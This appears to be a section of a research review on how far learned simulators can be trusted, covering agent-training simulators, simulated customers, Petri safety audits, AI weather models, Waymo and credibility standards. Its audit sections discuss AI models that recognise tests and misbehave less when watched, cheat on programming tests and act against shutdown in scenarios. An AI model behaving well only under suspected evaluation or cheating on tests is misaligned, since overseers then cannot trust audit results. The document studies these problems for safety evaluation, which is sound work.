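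### A correct reply over a wrong record

A simulator can also give the agent exactly the right reply while getting the state wrong. This happened often in four of the models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a request should have caused five changes, 73 to 90 per cent of their wrong states came with a correct reply.

In a safety test, such an error can hide the harm that the test is meant to find. For example, an agent asked to archive a customer's old invoices might delete the whole folder by mistake. If the simulator replies that the operation succeeded but records no change, the conversation shows a routine success and the final data still contains all the invoices. Liu and colleagues found that many models reported no changes in cases where there should have been five or more. A simulator could also make the opposite error by ignoring a permission check and recording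 damage that the real program would have prevented.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 often gave the text of a reply without the structure around it, so their replies rarely matched the real ones when the state should have changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be safer to use, because a developer can tell from a mismatched reply that something is wrong. But noticing the mismatch requires the real reply, which a developer doesn't have when using a simulator because the real program is unavailable.

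The benchmark is easier than real use in two ways. First, each case starts from the correct state, so errors can't build up as they can in a long task. If a simulator handles single changes correctly 81 per cent of the time, the best rate in the table, and its errors are independent, the state will be entirely right after five changes only about 35 per cent of the time. Second, the benchmark gives the model the program's code. A developer who has the code and the data can usually run the program instead, which is cheaper and always right. Simulators are most useful where the code is missing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to that setting.

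Training a small model for the job helped somewhat. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 6,230 examples from other environments, got 45 per cent of the states right, more than any of the seven large models. It did better than the large models on requests with up to four changes, but almost as badly on requests with five.

### Agents that learned from simulated software

Even so, agents trained on simulated software get better at using real software. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, in which GPT-4o-mini generates web pages and phone screens. It predicts in a sentence what a click will lead to, drafts the content of the new page, then turns the draft into a structured list of buttons and text with their positions. Fixed rules handle simple actions such as scrolling. GPT-4o-mini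 also explores these pages, and a small agent learns by imitating it.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods, together called Simia. In the first, a language model writes complete examples of an agent at work, including the software's replies, and the agent being trained learns to imitate them. In the second, the model o4-mini simulates the software while the agent practises, then decides whether the agent completed the task. This second method trains the agent with group relative policy optimisation, which PrimeSim also uses for robots.

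Both teams compared simulated training with training in the environment used for the test. These are the agents' success rates:

| Test | Before this training | Trained in the real environment | Trained in the simulated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench, two applications (Simia) | 57.8% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| OfficeBench, three applications (Simia) | 27.3% | 28.6% | 34.5% |
| WebArena (UI-Simulator) | 2.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
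| AndroidWorld (UI-Simulator) | 0% | 4.7% | 8.6% |

"Real" here means working software set up for a benchmark, such as a copy of a shopping site, not a live service with customers. The success rates in the last two rows are low because the agents were small models. WebArena has 812 tasks, so its three rates mean about 19, 35 and 51 completed tasks. The improvement over the untrained agent is too large to be chance. The lead of simulated over real training is less certain, since two equally good agents would differ by 16 or more tasks by chance a little under 10% of the time.

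A simulated environment might teach an agent better than a real one. Wang and colleagues point out that a search on a real test site often finds nothing, because the site stocks few products, and that many pages require a login. A simulator can always invent a result or an account. In OfficeBench, the real software returns a short, fixed message when a request fails. Li and colleagues show a case in which the simulator instead returned an explanation that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan.

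*EnvSimBench* would count that helpful explanation as an error, because the real program would not have given it. But an agent can still learn to use its tools from a reply that is wrong in detail, as with the invented temperature for Seattle. A simulator can therefore train agents successfully despite low scores for predicting states, and that success is poor evidence that it can measure how often an agent fails. A higher success rate also does not show whether the agent has learned to exploit the simulator. If simulated deletions seldom change anything, an agent has no reason to learn to be careful with them.

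Simia also reports results on another benchmark, τ²-bench, in which the software is real but GPT-4.1 plays the customers. Training on simulated examples raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 37 to 59 per cent, above GPT-4o's 54. This is evidence of how the model would perform with human customers only if GPT-4.1 behaves like them.

### Customers who differ from people

Two studies have compared simulated customers with real people, both using τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's rules. A brief describes what the customer wants. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

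In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake this difference of almost 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of the tasks. The team had run each task five times with a simulated customer, used the results to sort the tasks into six levels of difficulty, and chosen three from each level. This selection fixed the success rate with simulated customers at 50 per cent over the 18 tasks. With American participants it was 45 per cent, which looks close.

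Errors on some groups of tasks were larger than the average error, and they went in both directions. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 31 per cent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with people only 39 per cent of the time. Task selection explains some of the first gap. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five times running in about a third of cases, so a few tasks probably looked harder than they were. Selection is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The average simulated success rate over all 115 tasks was 68 per cent, so tasks that scored 60 per cent in five runs would probably have stayed near that level or risen in further runs. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could change its result considerably.

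Seshadri and colleagues also measured calibration error, here the average gap between simulated and real success rates over the six levels. It varied between groups of people. The following figures are for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
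| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

With about 40 people in each group and four tasks per person, chance alone would produce a calibration error of roughly 5 points. The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant and grew with age, while the differences between countries were not significant. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded with 52 per cent of speakers of the standard dialect and 33 per cent of speakers of the other, although the second group had only 22 members. A developer who relied on a single simulated customer would get a single success rate and would not learn that the agent serves one group much worse than another.

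The reasons for failure differed as well. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24 per cent of those with people. With people, the customer usually caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the brief or leaving part of it out. A developer who relied on the simulated customers would therefore work on the agent's use of tools and neglect its handling of confused customers. *WorldFailBench* found a similar mismatch in robot simulators.

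### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered more simulators and all 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, in up to 77.8 per cent of conversations. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people, but the researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following their instructions.

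The simulated customers were too cooperative. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent contained polite phrases, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while several simulators politely tried another approach. An agent that deals only with such simulated customers never has to work out what an annoyed person wants from incomplete information.

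The study averages six scores into an index from 0 to 100: four for behaviour, one for the agent's success rate and one for how the customer rates the conversation. Comparing one batch of people with another gave a score of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better.

A simulated customer that sounds less human can still give a better estimate of how often an agent would succeed. GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores for communication style, 31.5, but the smallest calibration error of all the main simulators, at 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between two batches of people. GPT-5.1 was much closer to people in style and in its reactions to problems, yet its calibration error was 17.2 points.

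Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human by giving it instructions based on what they had learned about people. In a test on 50 tasks, some features of the conversations became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower change. They told the simulated customer to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst.

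The study also shows how hard it is to determine the right answer when people are involved. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, participants judged 71 per cent successful. Of those it scored as successes, they judged a third to be failures or only partly successful. People may be wrong about whether an agent followed the company's rules, and researchers have found errors in some of the benchmark's tasks. But even a simulator that predicted τ-bench's scores perfectly would be a poor guide to whether customers were satisfied.

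In both studies, paid participants acted out disputes with none of their own money at stake. Real customers, who could lose money, may be angrier, more persistent or more careful, so the true gap could be larger than the one measured. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty. If the team draws that set at random, it can also use the results to correct the simulated success rate, by the method described for robots in the section on paired trials.

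### When the agent recognises a test

Developers also use simulated scenarios to look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a shutdown. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model works from a few lines of instructions. For each test, it simulates a new workplace by writing everything the tested model receives, including the company's instructions, the user's messages and the output of any tools. The auditor can back up and try a different approach. Another model then reads the conversation and scores it for different kinds of misconduct.

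A capable model may notice that the workplace is fake. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it breaks an assumption behind every earlier test in this report, that the policy's behaviour depends on the situation and not on whether the situation is real. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $a$ be the rate of misconduct when a model believes it is in a test, $b$ the rate when it doesn't, and $q$ the share of conversations in which it believes so. The overall rate is

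$$qa+(1-q)b$$

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of conversations when it suspects a test ($a$) and in 10 per cent when it doesn't ($b$). If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of audit conversations, the misconduct rate in the audits will be 1.9 per cent. If it suspects a test in 5 per cent of real conversations, the rate after release will be about 9.6 per cent, five times as high.

*Petri 2.0* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and released Petri, describes two measures against this. The first is a filter, a language model that reads each of the auditor's messages before the tested model receives it and requests a new version if it looks implausible. For the second, staff rewrote the scenario instructions to include more background, specific names and places, and temptations that appear later and less conspicuously.

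On Claude models, the median reduction in evaluation awareness, relative to the earlier rate, was 22 per cent with the new instructions, 37 per cent with the filter and 47 per cent with both. In the example above, a 47 per cent reduction would raise the measured rate of misconduct from 1.9 to 5.7 per cent, still well below 9.6 per cent. These reductions cover only cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced suspicion that models did not put in writing.

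For most models, the rate of misconduct stayed about the same. Drastic actions that nobody had asked for became less common in several models, but probably not because their conduct had improved. When Anthropic's staff read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came late and among mundane details. Making the test more realistic had also made it a test of attention. To interpret the result, an auditor needs to know in how many conversations the model noticed the opportunity.

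Following work by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic separates two kinds of clues that a scenario is a test: clues in the environment, such as a tool that contradicts itself, and clues in the task, such as giving a model unusual power and a reason to abuse it. An auditor can repair the environment, but better writing can't remove the clues in the task when they come from the situation being tested, as they often do.

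### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on what the tested model writes about its suspicions. Their method, which also builds on Souly and colleagues, uses another language model as a judge. The judge reads one conversation from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. It repeats this with many real conversations, and the realism win rate is the share of comparisons that the audit wins. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the audit would win about half.

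The audits tested whether models cheat at programming. Each asked a model to fix a software fault, told it not to alter the tests, and included a test that could not be passed without cheating. With Petri's usual method, the audits won 4.6 per cent of comparisons. The win rate rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor had a library of real materials, including instructions from deployed products, definitions of real tools and existing software projects.

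The library helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one such scenario, the tested model learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate was close to zero even with the library. It reached 15.0 per cent when the team only rewrote the scenario in more detail, and 19.3 per cent when they also used the library.

A win rate of one half may be the wrong target for such scenarios. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real conversations with each other, those containing harmful requests usually lost to ordinary programming sessions. A harmful audit should therefore be compared with a real conversation that is equally harmful. The model should be as suspicious in the audit as it would be in use, so $q$ in the formula should be the same in both. It need not be zero, because models are sometimes suspicious after release too. In a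 separate check, Kissane and colleagues gave real harmful requests to two Claude models, and about 1 per cent of the time the models wrote that they might be in a test.

Menon, a researcher on the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, found that the win rate also depends on reading order, because judges favoured the conversation they read second. Menon compared each of ten audits about shutdown and sabotage of monitoring with ten real conversations, in both orders. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points when the judge was the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet described a conversation as a carefully built test when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

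Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but the same audits can still look fairly realistic or obviously fake depending on the judge. Their balanced win rates were 28 to 45 per cent with Sonnet as the judge and 4 to 7 per cent with Opus. When Menon showed the judges one conversation at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 10, no audit scored higher than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero.

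These results come from only 20 conversations and two judges from one company. The rise from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent reported by Kissane and colleagues probably reflects a real improvement, because the same judge and procedure produced both numbers and two other measures of realism also improved. But these results suggest that a stronger judge might have produced a much lower figure, so 32.8 per cent can't be read as two thirds of the way to perfect realism.

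Neither way of asking is obviously better. Menon's second test resembles deployment in that the model sees one conversation at a time, with no real example beside it. But nobody asks a deployed model whether its conversation is real, and the question itself invites suspicion. For a safety claim, it seems prudent to use the strongest judge available, in both orders and with both kinds of question, and to rely on the result least favorable to the simulator.

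Auditors can make scenarios more convincing by running the tested model inside a real programming tool, so that its instructions and tools are genuine. They can also draft each message several times and send the most plausible version, or start from the opening of a real conversation so that they have less to invent. These methods take effort that could have gone into trying more scenarios, so they are worthwhile only if realism makes audit results more accurate.

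### Looking real and predicting behaviour

Realism matters because an audit that looks fake will miss the misconduct of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Running more such audits wouldn't help, just as more simulated runs can't correct an error in the simulator.

The evidence that current models do this in the programming audits is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in Kissane and colleagues' realistic audits as in their unrealistic ones. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide. Suspicion may have made little difference to these models, in which case the cruder audits were accurate enough. Alternatively, even the realistic audits may not have been realistic enough to change the models' behaviour. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at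 least 99 per cent sure. If so, raising the win rate from 5 to 33 per cent would have no effect, and the similar cheating rates would be falsely reassuring.

A realistic simulation can still get behaviour wrong. *EnvSimBench* reports simulators that gave correct replies but kept wrong records, and GPT-5.1 was realistic but inaccurate when it played a customer. A judge who read only the conversation would have preferred the less accurate simulator or noticed nothing.

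The largest gap between an audit and a forecast is that audits don't sample situations in proportion to how often they arise. Petri's library has 181 scenarios, which people wrote because they might provoke misconduct. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios. To predict a rate after release, a developer would have to weight each kind of situation by its share of real use:

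$$\text{predicted rate}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the rate of misconduct that the audit finds in situations of type $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of real conversations that are of this type. If 1 per cent of programming sessions include a test that can't be passed honestly, and the model cheats in 20 per cent of those, the developer should expect cheating of this kind in 2 sessions out of 1,000. An audit made up entirely of impossible tests would report 20 per cent, which is the correct rate for sessions with such tests but not for programming sessions overall. Even a perfectly realistic simulation would improve only the estimates of $p_i$, and the weights $w_i$ would still have to come from records of real use.

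The direct way to validate an audit is to write down such a prediction before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. The work on Petri described here only compares how audits and real conversations look, and how much misconduct different audits find.

Such a comparison would be feasible for fairly common behaviour. If the predicted rate is 2 in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 real sessions should contain about 20 cases, give or take 9. Finding 40 would show that the audit's predicted rate was too low. Recognising the cases is harder. A language model that wrongly flags 1 honest session in 200 would produce about 50 false alarms in that sample, more than twice the number of real cases, so people would have to check every session it flagged. They would also have to read some of the sessions it passed to estimate how many cases it missed.

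The rate of disastrous behaviour is much harder to estimate for a model that has never attempted it. By the rule of three, 10,000 sessions without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which could mean 300 incidents a day in a product with a million daily sessions. A team can still test the audit's predictions for milder and more frequent misconduct, such as cheating on tests or misreporting finished work. Accurate predictions there would justify more trust in the audit, but a model might reveal minor misconduct and be much more likely to conceal something serious.

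## Evidence from deployed systems and engineering standards

Weather centres already use learned simulators every day. ECMWF made its AI model, AIFS, an official forecasting system alongside its physics-based one in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It can check each forecast against the actual weather within days, but it has to decide whether a version of the model is good enough before releasing it.

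### How ECMWF accepts a new model

Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues (2018), in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS*, describe the procedure for the physics-based model. An upgrade takes 9 to 12 months:

1. Researchers rerun a recent summer and winter with each proposed change and compare the results with the current model's. They do this at low resolution, which costs about 7 per cent as much as the full version for a single forecast.
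2. They combine the changes, perhaps 100 of them, and test the result at full resolution. Faults that appear only at full resolution therefore come to light late, when it is hard to tell which change caused them.
3. The new version runs every day beside the current one, for at least four weeks, or about three months if the resolution changes. In the last phase nobody may alter its results, and users receive its forecasts to test their own software.
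4. A scorecard shows, for each variable, region and forecast range, whether the new version is significantly better or worse.

ECMWF doesn't combine the scorecard into one number, because a single number can hide what has changed. It also accepts that some scores will get worse, because a forecast contains errors that cancel, and correcting one can expose another. ECMWF uses judgement to decide whether to accept a change, which is reasonable when the worse score is for rainfall in one region. A robotics team would want a bad score on some entries, such as contact with people, to be enough to reject the change.

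Buizza and colleagues estimate that confirming a typical 0.5 per cent change in a score can take six months of forecasts, partly because errors on neighbouring days are related. Tropical cyclones are also rare in a few months of forecasts, so ECMWF adds reruns of past years and looks at similar but weaker storms.

Test results can mislead when a model helped produce the data it is checked against. ECMWF, for example, often compares forecasts with its own estimate of the weather, which its model helped to produce. An upgrade that improves the estimate can make short-range forecasts look worse. A robotics team would have the same problem if it used a tracker trained on its simulator's videos to locate real cups.

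### Upgrading the AI model

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced both its physics-based system and its AI ensemble with new versions. The AI ensemble takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, and ECMWF had found that the existing AI version performed worse when it started from the new system's data. It therefore trained the new AI version partly on that data. ECMWF's scorecards for the new AI version cover January to March 2026, and the training data ended in 2024, so the test didn't reuse training cases.

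The final test phase for the AI models began on 14 April, four weeks before release. ECMWF told users not to use the physics-based system's test forecasts in operations. On release, it updated its public lists of known issues for both kinds of model.

Another problem for such tests is that many AI systems are trained on the same scores that forecasters use to judge them, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). More than 200 experts discussed this problem at a workshop in October 2025. Training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, and training on others makes them predict too much rain. A model trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has an advantage when it is also tested on the CRPS, so a scorecard should include measures that no model was trained on.

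After the workshop, a project to compare weather models drew up a shared plan for testing AI and physics-based models on the same global data. The tests cover physical consistency, extreme weather and regions that global studies often neglect, and the plan aims to avoid overlap between training and test data.

Most users can't run such a comparison themselves. *BEACON*, a testbed at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), is meant to give insurers, grid operators and governments an independent comparison. It builds on METplus, verification software that many forecast centres already use. One of its displays shows which of four AI models did best at each weather station, and marks a tie when models are within 3 per cent. BEACON is still in development, so for now it is better evidence of what an independent test could look like than of which models are ready. Most of the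 robot simulators described in earlier sections have only their developers' own tests.

### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Wallace Hogsett, then its science officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the centre and its partners tested the models before using them for any decision. As forecasters gained experience with the models, they gradually added them as one of several sources of guidance.

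Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts on the same occasions in 2025. These are the average errors:

| | Official forecast | DeepMind | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position 3 days ahead | 151 km | 123 km | 103 |
| Atlantic, position 5 days ahead | 312 km | 321 km | 59 |
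| Eastern Pacific, position 3 days ahead | 97 km | 84 km | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, position 5 days ahead | 207 km | 162 km | 49 |
| Atlantic, wind 3 days ahead | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots | 104 |
| Eastern Pacific, wind 3 days ahead | 10.5 knots | 12.9 knots | 87 |

Hogsett also said that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. The table supports this for wind in the eastern Pacific but not for position at most ranges. Forecasters could consult the AI model while writing the official forecast, so the comparison does not separate human skill from the AI model's. The centre issues a forecast every six hours, so many forecasts cover the same storm and the samples are effectively smaller than the counts suggest. The 59 five-day forecasts come from a handful of long-lived storms.

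DeepMind's lead in forecasting hurricane position grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September its five-day errors were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts. But its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii, jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily towards the right track. Someone deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer a steady forecast to one that is slightly more accurate on average.

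In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The leading physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane that year, and Hogsett had warned against judging a model by one storm.

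ECMWF's AI model shows why a simulator has to be accepted for a stated use. In 2025 the model forecast hurricane positions better than ECMWF's physics-based model but had no skill in forecasting hurricane strength. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its earlier size in reruns of 2025. The correction applies only to the single forecast, so the ensemble still makes storms too weak. The developers already knew about the fault when they ran that test, so forecasts of new storms will be better evidence of whether the correction works.

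The hurricane centre also uses its past errors to show the public how uncertain its forecasts are. The cone on its maps consists of circles sized to contain two thirds of the official position errors from the past five years. For 2026, the five-day circle in the Atlantic has a radius of 370 kilometres. If developers replace a learned model every year, no version builds up five years of errors. They can instead test the new version on old storms, but only storms that weren't in its training data.

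### The Waymo World Model and the road

A weather model's forecasts go straight to users, so checking the forecasts is a direct test of the model. But developers of driverless cars keep the simulator on their own computers and put only the driving software on the road.

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes. The model generates a car's camera footage and the readings of its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can choose the car's actions, move other road users, or request snow or nightfall in words. They can also replay a recorded drive with the car following a different route. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant.

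The announcement supports its claims of realism with videos, but includes no error rates, no comparison of generated and real lidar readings for the same drive, and no paired trials. The videos are evidence at L0 (visual plausibility) on Yu and colleagues' ladder. They show that the model can produce an elephant on a road, but not whether the elephant moves as a real one would when a car approaches. The simulator could still help engineers find failures that they then confirm in another way.

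Waymo has published far more about its cars. In September 2026 it reported that, over 271 million driverless miles, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies cover different kinds of crash, but both found far fewer for Waymo.

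Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's principles for building AI as "validated by our safety data". The data are good evidence about the whole service, but they can't validate one component, such as a simulator, because the crash rate also depends on the sensors, the driving software, the choice of roads and years of real testing. They are even weaker evidence about the Waymo World Model, because Waymo's cars had already driven nearly 200 million miles when the company announced it. Roughly three quarters of the miles in the crash analysis therefore came before the announcement.

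Bad news from the road is just as hard to trace to the simulator. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and there had been a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. (The headline is misleading, since the order covered only California and Waymo itself extended the pause to its other cities.)

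The simulator might have lacked realistic closures, or it might have simulated them correctly and the software failed on the road for another reason. Engineers might also have seen the failure in simulation and believed they had fixed it. An injury-crash rate is a poor measure of how cars handle closures, because a car that enters one without hitting anybody endangers the people working there but doesn't add to the crash count.

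Waymo could test the simulator by replaying the approach to each closure with the software the cars were running at the time. If the simulated cars stay out of closures that the real cars entered, the simulator is getting something important wrong. The test should also include closures that real cars handled well, because testing only on failures would favor a simulator that predicts failure too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The fix made after May offers another check. If simulated cars with the fix avoided closures, the November incidents count against the simulator's prediction.

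### What credibility standards ask for

Engineers had to decide when to trust simulations long before anyone trained one on video. NASA's standard, introduced in the first section, covers simulations used in its programmes, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard, ASME V&V 40, covers models of medical devices. Under both, engineers assess how much harm a wrong decision would do and how heavily the decision relies on the simulation. The evidence has to be stronger as the potential harm and the reliance increase. For example, a simulator used only to choose which policies to try on a padded dummy needs less evidence than one that replaces the dummy.

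The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles allow a manufacturer to use simulation as evidence if it shows that its simulation tools are credible, which includes comparing their results with physical tests. UN guidelines on automated driving contain much the same condition. The UN forum for vehicle rules had planned to vote in June 2026 on a global regulation for automated driving, so the rules that apply to manufacturers may have changed.

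The documents differ in detail but share most of these steps:

| Step | What the developer has to document | What is harder with a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | The decision and the conditions it covers | Anyone can type a new prompt, so the possible inputs have no natural limit |
| Consequence of error | The possible harm, and how far the decision rests on the simulator | Nothing in particular |
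| Verification | That the program solves its equations accurately | It has no equations for how a cup moves |
| Validation | Agreement with real tests under relevant conditions | Judging which conditions resemble the tested ones |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for the result | The model's own confidence may be wrong in unfamiliar scenes |
| Limits and history | Where not to use it, and how it has performed | Retraining can change both |

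A learned simulator's lack of equations matters most for verification. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can calculate that a cup dropped from 80 centimetres takes 0.40 seconds to land. With a simple time-stepping method, halving the step should halve the error. A learned simulator may also get 0.40 seconds, but that validates it only for drops like the ones tested. More computation doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the right answer, because it may converge on physics it learned wrongly. Verification can still catch ordinary mistakes, such as feeding the model each action one frame late.

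Engineers also have a reason to trust an equation-based simulator in cases they haven't tested. If it handles gravity correctly in one simulated kitchen, they don't need to check gravity again in the next. Confidence in a learned simulator has to come from the range of its training data, which the developer may not fully know.

The difficulty of validating a learned model without equations is easy to exaggerate. The equations in ECMWF's physics-based model don't prevent errors that cancel each other out, and ECMWF relies heavily on comparing a new version's performance with the old one's. The same procedure works for a learned weather model with few changes because new outcomes can be observed every day. Rare accidents don't provide daily outcomes to test against, so the lack of equations is a bigger problem for a developer simulating them.

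The standards are even harder to apply when a simulator is retrained. If an engineer corrects the friction in a conventional simulator, the code for gravity stays the same, and a test of sliding cups may be enough. Retraining a neural network, however, can change any of its predictions. Even a small change can have a large effect, as when the tiny repair to the video simulator Prophet greatly improved the policies trained in it. NASA counts a model's history of use as evidence, but after retraining, much of that history applies to the old version.

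A developer can limit the problem by freezing a version before its final tests, as ECMWF does, and releasing updates less often. Each new version still needs its own trials.

### An acceptance file for a household robot

Suppose a company wants to use a learned video simulator to approve a robot that carries cups and plates in kitchens around people. The robot does 50 tasks a day in each home. The team first proposes to release any policy that completes a million simulated tasks without touching anyone.

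To find out whether that would be safe, it draws 600 kitchen scenes at random and runs the current policy in each, both in the simulator and on a real robot with a padded dummy. The real robot touches the dummy in 12 scenes. The simulator predicts a touch in 24 scenes, including 9 of those 12, so it misses a quarter of the real touches, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 57 per cent.

The simulator is useful for finding problems. The real robot touched the dummy in 9 of the 24 scenes the simulator flagged, about 19 times the rate in random scenes. The simulator is much less useful for showing that a scene is safe. The robot also touched the dummy in 3 of the 576 scenes the simulator passed, or about 1 in 190. At that rate, even a robot that avoided every flagged scene would touch someone about every four days.

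Hard blows need a much stricter limit. If the company will accept at most one per home in ten years, the limit is one in about 180,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the team would need about 550,000 real trials without a hard blow to show that the policy meets this limit. At two minutes each, ten robots would have to run day and night for 76 days, and the team would have to start again after any change to the policy. Simulated runs can't replace those trials, because video doesn't show force and the simulator misses some touches.

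The team therefore rejects its first proposal and fits a separate device that cuts power to the arm above a set force. Engineers can test it with a force gauge, whatever policy the robot runs. The simulator gets a smaller job:

| Entry | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Rejecting poor policies and choosing scenes for dummy trials |
| Conditions | One robot model, cups and plates, adults, tasks of up to 20 seconds |
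| Excluded | Children, pets, knives, hot drinks, any claim about force |
| Consequence of error | A missed danger goes on to the dummy trials and the force limiter |
| Evidence | 600 paired trials, with 9 of 12 touches found and 15 false alarms |
| Uncertainty | Share of touches missed: 5 to 57 per cent |
| Version | Simulator weights and settings, cameras and policy, all frozen |
| Retest | After a change to any of these, using newly drawn scenes |

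The exclusions exist because the force limiter can't prevent every harm. It stops a robot from pushing someone hard, but not from spilling tea on them.

The team uses the flagged scenes to improve the policy, then runs the final version in 600 new dummy trials. It touches the dummy in 3 of them, a rate of 0.5 per cent with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. Before starting a supervised trial in 20 homes, the team uses this interval to write down a prediction of between 10 and 150 light touches in the first 10,000 tasks, which will take ten days. Contact sensors on the arm will count the touches.

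People may move differently from a dummy, for instance by reaching for the cup the robot is carrying. If the count passes 150, the team stops the trial, because the dummy trials did not predict well what happens in real kitchens. If the count stays within the range, the team can continue under the same conditions. It then follows ECMWF's example by comparing predictions with outcomes every week and publishing a list of known faults. If the robot gets a new camera, the team repeats the dummy trials, even if the simulator and the policy have not changed.
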